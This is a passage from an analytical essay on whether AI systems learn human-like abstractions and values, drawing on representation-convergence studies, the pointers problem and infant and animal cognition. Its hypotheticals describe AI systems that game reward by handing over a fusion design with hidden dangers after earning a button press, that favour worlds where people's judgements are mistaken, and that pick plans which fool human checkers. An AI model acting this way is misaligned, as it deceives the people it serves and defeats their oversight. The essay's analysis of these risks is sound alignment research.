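Adversarial images are a more systematic test. A researcher searches for changes to a picture that people barely notice but that make a model give a different answer. The apple that a classifier labeled a toaster came from this kind of search, so the classifier's categories matched ours only on ordinary pictures.

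Stanislav Fort and colleagues built classifiers that had to agree across several resolutions, and a simple calculation shows why these were harder to fool. Suppose noise changes each pixel's brightness by about 8 levels, at random and independently. If the classifier also examines a version in which each block of 8 × 8 pixels is averaged into one, the 64 changes mostly cancel, leaving a change of about 8/√64, or one level. To fool the classifier at every resolution, a researcher has to change large patches of the picture in the same direction. People can see such changes, which is why the successful attacks looked meaningful.

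These classifiers offer some hope that AI systems can share human categories even on unusual inputs. But requiring them to agree across resolutions imitates a feature of human sight, since people recognise a mug both across the room and in the hand. So the closer match to human categories depended on giving the classifiers a limit like our own, as the convergent abstraction hypothesis would predict.

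### Are models approaching one representation?

Each of these tests examines one variable. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which researchers at MIT proposed in 2024, is more general. It holds that as models improve, they represent the same items in increasingly similar ways, because they are all approximating the statistics of the world that produced their data. This would apply even to a model trained on text and one trained on pictures. *Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) quotes the claim that different models "are all trying to arrive at a representation of reality". If the hypothesis is true, it would strongly support the natural abstraction hypothesis.

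One common way to measure the similarity is to compare neighbours. Take n photographs with captions, and let a vision model represent the photographs while a language model represents the captions. For each item i, list the k items closest to it in each model. The similarity is the average overlap between the two lists:

similarity = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists of neighbours for item i. With 1,001 items and ten neighbours each, two unrelated models would score about 1%, because each of the other 1,000 items has a ten in 1,000 chance of being on a given list. Other measures compare all the distances among the items at once.

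*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some of those other measures rise with the size of the models even when the models have nothing in common. One reason is that larger models describe each item with more numbers, which makes accidental similarity more likely. The other is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best match between the deeper models tends to be closer by chance.

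To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items in one model, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. They then counted only the part of a similarity score that exceeded the scores from nearly all the shuffled versions. After this correction, most of the convergence in the overall measures disappeared. The overlap in items' neighbours remained, even between vision and language models, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compared relations between items separately from distances, for small neighbourhoods and for the whole set, and also found that the convergence was in the relations.

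There is good evidence that different models represent the same things as similar. This is weaker than the original hypothesis, and it doesn't show which variables the models have. Two models could both place a picture of three dogs near a picture of two dogs because both pictures contain dogs, without either model representing number. Two models could also match on nearly every ordinary photograph and still respond quite differently to an adversarial one.

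### Learning from what people have made

The agreement may also come from the data. Vision models learn largely from photographs that people chose to take, and language models learn from what people chose to write. If photographers and writers both pay attention to dogs, and hardly ever to the left halves of dogs, two models could agree about dogs because both learned the category from human choices, without either finding it independently. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work had attributed some of the convergence to shared training data, similar scale and similar training goals.

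Rusnak's results illustrate the problem. He found that vision models, including one trained on images without any text, agree more about beautiful photographs than about unattractive ones. He takes this as a sign that beauty has a basis in the world, though he also argues that people's photographs and captions help models find it. A simpler explanation is that attractive photographs tend to follow familiar rules, such as putting one clear subject against a plain background. Models trained on millions of such pictures would agree about them whether or not beauty has a basis in the world.

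Human influence matters far less for objects than for agents. People decide which videos to film and upload, but not how a ball rolls behind a sofa. A model that learns from video that hidden objects persist has therefore learned this mostly from the world. Editing may even make persistence harder to learn, since cuts make objects vanish and appear. Human writing, however, constantly describes people as wanting, seeing and believing things, so a model trained on text would acquire words for goals and minds even if describing people this way predicted their behaviour poorly.

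V-JEPA would be a good subject for the barrier test that Uller used with infant chimpanzees, because it learned from video without text. Suppose that, once the barrier was gone, the model's prediction error was higher for a needless jump than for a straight path, but not if the barrier had never been in the way in the earlier videos. The model would then have found something like the concept of a goal from video alone.

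## Are human values defined over objects, numbers and agents?

If a model learned a variable for goals from video alone, that would help alignment only if human values are about goals, or about things a learner can build from goals, objects and numbers. The argument from animal minds assumes they are, as its fifth premise, but this is only partly true. The core systems supply important parts of many everyday values, but they leave out ownership, consent and suffering.

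### Values take latent variables as inputs

A mother whose son lives abroad wants him to be well. If he fell ill and someone kept sending her cheerful messages in his name, she would feel just as content, but she would not have what she wanted. Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that most human values are similarly about latent variables, which people infer from what they see and hear. Wanting the taste of a peach is an exception, because it is a desire for the experience itself.

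Wentworth models a person as an agent that chooses the action with the best expected result. If L₁ to Lₙ are the latent variables in the person's model, and u gives the worth of each combination of them, the person picks the action a that maximises

E[ u(L₁, …, Lₙ) | a ]

where E is the average over everything the person thinks the latent variables might be. The person can only ever work with this average, but u itself depends on the true values. That is why the mother wants her son to be well and not just to believe that he is. People can also value things they will never affect or find out about, such as the happiness of a stranger on another continent. None of their choices would reveal that value, so an AI system that learned only from what people do would miss it.

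To act on u, an AI system needs something in its own model that corresponds to each of the person's latent variables. Suppose a family treasures a grandmother's watch. In their view the original is worth 10 and a replica is worth 1, however good it looks. The system has a variable A for whether the watch looks right, but no variable I for whether it is the original. The best it can learn is an average over the variable it lacks:

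û(A) = Σᵢ P(I = i | A) × u(A, i)

If 99% of the watches that look right are originals, the system values such a watch at 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1, or 9.91. This is nearly correct as long as nobody interferes. But if the system makes a perfect copy and sells the original, it will still value the copy at 9.91, when the family would value it at 1. The missing variable does little harm until the system acts, because its actions break the correlation between looking right and being an original.

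Wentworth gives a grimmer example, in which an AI system shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that gets little news coverage. The pictures show no sign of it, so the person ranks that world as highly as the others. The person gives low rankings only to worlds where the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The system may then learn that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. In that case, it has learned to predict the person's estimate of how good a world is, and it will favour worlds where that estimate is wrong.

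Some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world. If a person values the happiness of ghosts, a system that adopts the person's model will make bad predictions, but a system with a better model will have no ghosts in its model and so cannot act on that value. Wentworth regards this as a real dilemma. One reply is that people often discover that something they cared about does not exist, and they have ways of revising their values when this happens. A system could learn how people would want it to handle such cases, and would then not need a general rule for translating every concept.

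Most things people value are easier to find in the world than ghosts. Wentworth points out that even an alien with a very different model could notice that trees resemble one another and learn about one tree by examining another. In the AXRP interview, he adds that natural abstractions would make human values much easier to learn. A system would only have to consider ways of valuing a limited set of large-scale things, rather than every possible way of valuing arrangements of quantum fields.

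### Three values and their variables

The table divides three ordinary values into parts that the core systems supply and parts that must come from somewhere else.

| Value | What the core systems supply | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a particular heirloom | One object that persists out of sight and moves on an unbroken path | Ownership, family history |
| Saving more lives rather than fewer | Approximate number, telling agents from other things | Exact number, death, the idea that each life counts equally |
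| Not harming someone | An agent, its goal, and contact that blocks the goal | Suffering, consent, fairness, interests beyond the present goal |

The object system suits heirlooms surprisingly well. A perfect replica differs from the original only in its past, and infants track objects much more by their paths than by their looks. But infants track objects for seconds or minutes, and an heirloom may spend 30 years in a drawer. To judge that it is still the same object, adults rely on memory, documents and the assumption that nobody has replaced it.

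The theorem about natural latents gives limited support here. It requires a learner to contain a variable that an observer can read from each of two separate parts of the data. If a replica matches the original watch exactly, nobody can tell from their present state which is which, and knowing would not improve any prediction about how either will behave. A learner could therefore predict watches perfectly without having a variable for the identity the family cares about. Real replicas are rarely perfect, so scratches and serial numbers usually reveal which watch is the original.

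Ownership is even further from what the object system represents. Someone who borrows a watch and someone who steals it may both move it from a bedside table to a jacket pocket. The difference is whether the owner agreed, and a mind that tracks only objects and their movements can't represent that.

Harm involves more of the agent system than the other two values do, but blocking a goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. A father who stops his daughter from running into the road blocks her goal but protects her. An unnoticed slow poison may harm someone for years without blocking any goal. Two boxers may hit each other as hard as an attacker would, and consent makes most of the moral difference. Suffering raises another difficulty because people disagree about which things can suffer, as the Ngöbe adults and American students did about plants.

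Infants may have some of the missing concepts early. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) reviews studies in which infants preferred a character who comforted someone over one who ignored the distress, one who protected a victim over one who attacked, and one who shared evenly over one who did not. Preferring even shares might require only comparing amounts, which chicks can also do. Adults also consider need, effort and past promises when judging fairness.

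Infants also seem to consider what a helper knows. Torabian and Grossman describe a puppet show in which a lion repeatedly chose one of two toys. Two elephants then lifted doors, one giving the lion access to the toy it had chosen and the other to the toy it hadn't. Ten-month-olds preferred the first elephant if both elephants had seen the lion choose, but had no preference if the elephants had been absent. This comes close to the distinction adults make between intentional and accidental help.

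### Does one more life count?

Number looks like the easiest variable in the table, but it is unclear whether people's values depend on approximate or exact number. An approximate number system with the Mundurucu's Weber fraction of 0.17 would correctly judge 101 people to be more than 100 about 52% of the time. Someone whose values relied on that estimate alone would be almost indifferent to the 101st person. Yet many people would say that this person's life matters as much as anyone else's. To act on that belief, they need exact number, which seems to depend on counting for quantities above three or four.

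But people sometimes offer about the same amount of money to save very different numbers of animals. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Different groups read that the plan would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88.

The approximate number system can't explain why the answers differed so little, because it easily distinguishes numbers that differ by a factor of 100. Even if the birds' value rose only with the logarithm of their number, people would have offered about 60% more for the largest group than for the smallest, but they offered only 10% more. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people were picturing a single bird soaked in oil and naming a sum that matched how the picture made them feel, so the number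 of birds hardly affected their answers.

People respond weakly to the number of human victims too, an effect that Paul Slovic and his colleagues call psychophysical numbing. In their 1997 study, participants rated a clean-water programme that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp more highly when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000, so they were responding partly to the proportion saved. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that people who saw only one appeal gave more when it was for a single identified sick child than when it was for a group of eight, but people who had to choose between the two appeals favoured the group.

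This reversal suggests that people do care how many victims there are but often don't take the number into account unless a comparison makes it obvious. It also means that an AI system would learn from records of donations that the number hardly matters, but from direct choices that it matters a good deal.

If people saw both sets of answers, most would probably stand by the direct choices. In that case, a system that aims at what people endorse on reflection should count lives exactly.

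But people can also care about everyone without using a number. A villager who wants all her neighbours out of a flooded valley can go through them by name, just as the Pirahã could put one balloon beside each spool without counting. She values each person, and the total matters only when she can't save them all.

### Helpers, hinderers and bonobos

Two minds can share a variable and still value it differently. The best-known comparison comes from a test that Kiley Hamlin and colleagues published in 2007. In the test, a shape with eyes tries and fails to climb a hill, and then either a helper pushes it up or a hinderer pushes it down. Infants who had watched both events mostly reached for the helper, which many psychologists took as an early sign of moral judgement.

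Krupenye and Hare (2018), in *Bonobos Prefer Individuals that Hinder Others over Those that Help*, showed similar films to 24 bonobos and let them choose between paper cut-outs of the two characters, each on top of a piece of apple. The bonobos chose the hinderer 62.5% of the time. Eleven favoured the hinderer and two the helper. In control films, the characters pushed an eyeless circle that never moved by itself, and the bonobos had no reliable preference, so a liking for downward pushes doesn't explain the result.

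Only the adults showed this preference clearly. In a second experiment, one person tried to return a dropped toy and another snatched it away. The 14 adult bonobos approached the snatcher on 61% of trials, and the eight younger ones on 45%. A third experiment first measured which of two people each of 18 adults preferred, and then usually gave that person the helper's role. Ten bonobos shifted towards the hinderer and three shifted the other way. This is weaker support than it seems, because a preference measured over four trials is partly luck, so some bonobos would have drifted back towards the other person whatever that person did.

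Krupenye and Hare suspect that hinderers look dominant and that bonobos are drawn to powerful allies. In a fourth experiment, bonobos chose on 60% of trials a shape that kept displacing another. If this explanation is right, the hill films are a poor example of one variable with two opposite values, because a bonobo may see one character win a struggle where an infant sees one character spoil another's plan.

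The evidence that infants prefer helpers has also weakened. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the test with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a much larger replication, combined results from hundreds of infants in dozens of laboratories and found that about half chose the helper, as they would by chance. It concludes that the preference in the hill test is weaker or develops later than earlier work suggested, or does not exist.

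Other evidence is more favourable. Woo and colleagues report that meta-analyses that include failed replications still find an overall preference for helpers. In their own online experiment, 11-month-olds looked more at a puppet that always returned a dropped ball than at one that always took it away. Geraci, Surian and colleagues found in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025) that five-day-old babies looked longer at helping than at hindering, but only when the displays were socially interactive. For the hill test itself, the large replication deserves more weight than a pool of small studies, since journals are more likely to publish small studies when they find an effect. The newborns' longer looking shows that they can tell the two events apart, but not necessarily that they approve of either.

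Infants are probably not judging character either. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (Pepe, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 14- and 15-month-olds watched one character help another push a boulder uphill while a third pushed them both back down. Later, a wall blocked the character who had been helped. The infants looked for an average of 20.9 seconds when the hinderer moved the wall and 17.2 seconds when the helper did, so they apparently expected the helper to help again. When a newcomer needed the wall moved, the times were nearly the same, at 19.4 and 19.6 seconds.

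Pepe and colleagues conclude that infants take helping as a sign that one individual cares about another, not as a sign of a generally kind nature. But when an old partner and a newcomer both needed help, infants in their study did not seem to expect the helper to choose the old partner, which fits this conclusion less well. Woo and colleagues cite several studies in which infants did extend their expectations to new individuals. But they also found that 11-month-olds could not reliably judge a puppet that behaved differently in just one of five events, which infants with a concept of good character should be able to do.

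Other primates add little to the comparison. In *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer*, Hirel, Meunier and colleagues (2025) showed 12 macaques the films used with bonobos. The macaques chose the helper 26 times and the hinderer 22 times, but they watched only about 40% of the films, so they may have missed what happened. According to Hirel and colleagues, chimpanzees and orangutans have preferred someone generous to someone selfish in tests with real people, while bonobos have shown no preference.

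Other evidence shows more clearly that values can differ even when the variables are the same. Pepe and colleagues mention studies in which adults thought well of people who behaved badly towards the adults' own rivals. Those adults understood what harm was and approved of it when it happened to a rival. Macaques that prefer to steal from someone who is unaware of them likewise use information about that person against her.

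An AI system could do the same. Suppose developers train one to maximise how often a user presses a button, and the user promises to press it in return for a fusion power plant design. The system may have a variable that matches exactly what she means by a good design. But its training gave it the goal of getting button presses, so it may still give her a design with dangerous side effects that she won't notice until after she has pressed the button.

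### Would a capable learner find "good"?

Objects and numbers are plausible natural abstractions, but people disagree about whether moral concepts are. If "good" is a natural abstraction, a capable learner may learn it, and the learner's concept should match ours even in situations nobody has faced before. If "good" is only a convergent abstraction, then because AI systems learned from human writing, they may agree with people about ordinary cases but disagree about extraordinary ones.

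The case for a natural concept begins with the problems that any group of agents would face. When agents with different goals share a world, each benefits from knowing who will keep an agreement, who takes without giving, and who can be trusted with power. These problems do not depend on having a primate's body. A learner also needn't share human motives to find the concept. People understand both selfishness and altruism, though they are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic.

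The speed of human learning offers further support. In AXRP, Wentworth observes that babies learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are far too many ways to sort pictures into two groups for anyone to rule out the wrong ones by trial and error, so babies must already favour certain categories. Children also seem to learn "mean" and "unfair" from fairly few examples, and they soon apply these words to new cases. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, acquired a similarly general concept of good in training. If so, further training towards someone's narrower aims could make such a model worse, and letting it make more decisions would be less dangerous than it sounds.

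Those who think the concept is only convergent argue from its history. Human moral instincts probably evolved in primates that lived and cooperated in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. An intelligent species organised like an ant colony might have little use for consent, or for fairness between individuals. Human cultures agree on much of morality, but this is weak evidence that other intelligent species would too, because all humans belong to one species. A language model's agreement is even weaker evidence, because the model learned its moral vocabulary from humans.

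They also worry about strong optimisation, which means searching a great many options for the one that scores highest. Suppose one possible plan in 100,000 is terrible but gets the top score because the AI system's concept of good is badly wrong about it. If the system compares 100 plans, there is about a 0.1% chance that they include such a plan, and people who check its choices will find it wise and kind. If it uses the same concept to compare a million plans, about ten will be like this, and it will almost certainly choose one. Adversarial images exploit the same weakness in image classifiers.

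A follow-up to Wentworth's post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), concludes that an approximate value function is almost never good enough, based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide once someone optimises for it. Having people approve each plan would not remove the danger, because a strong enough search for plans that look good to people will find some that look good but aren't.

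"Almost never" is too strong, because the size of the loss depends on the kind of error. Suppose the system's scores and the true values both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.95. The plan with the highest score will then, on average, be about 90% as far above a typical plan as its score implies, however many plans the system compares. The disaster in the earlier example came from rare but enormous errors. The dispute about moral concepts is therefore partly about whether an AI system's concept of good has errors of that kind. Image classifiers had them, and nobody has shown that moral concepts in language models are free of them.

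The present evidence favours the convergent view for "good" as a whole. Infants may start with something closer to "cares about her" than to "is good", and adults' moral judgements depend on whose side the victim is on. There is a stronger case that parts of the concept, such as helping someone reach a goal, are natural, because they help predict what agents will do. But a defender of the natural view can point out that people's judgements also go wrong in unusual cases, as they did with the 200,000 birds. An AI system that counted every bird would depart from what people offered to pay and perhaps come closer to what they value.

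Researchers could test this by searching for the actions that a model rates as kindest and giving people plenty of time and information to examine them. People might find the actions strange at first and then agree that they are kind. Or they might see nothing kind in them, which would mean the model's concept matches theirs only in ordinary cases.
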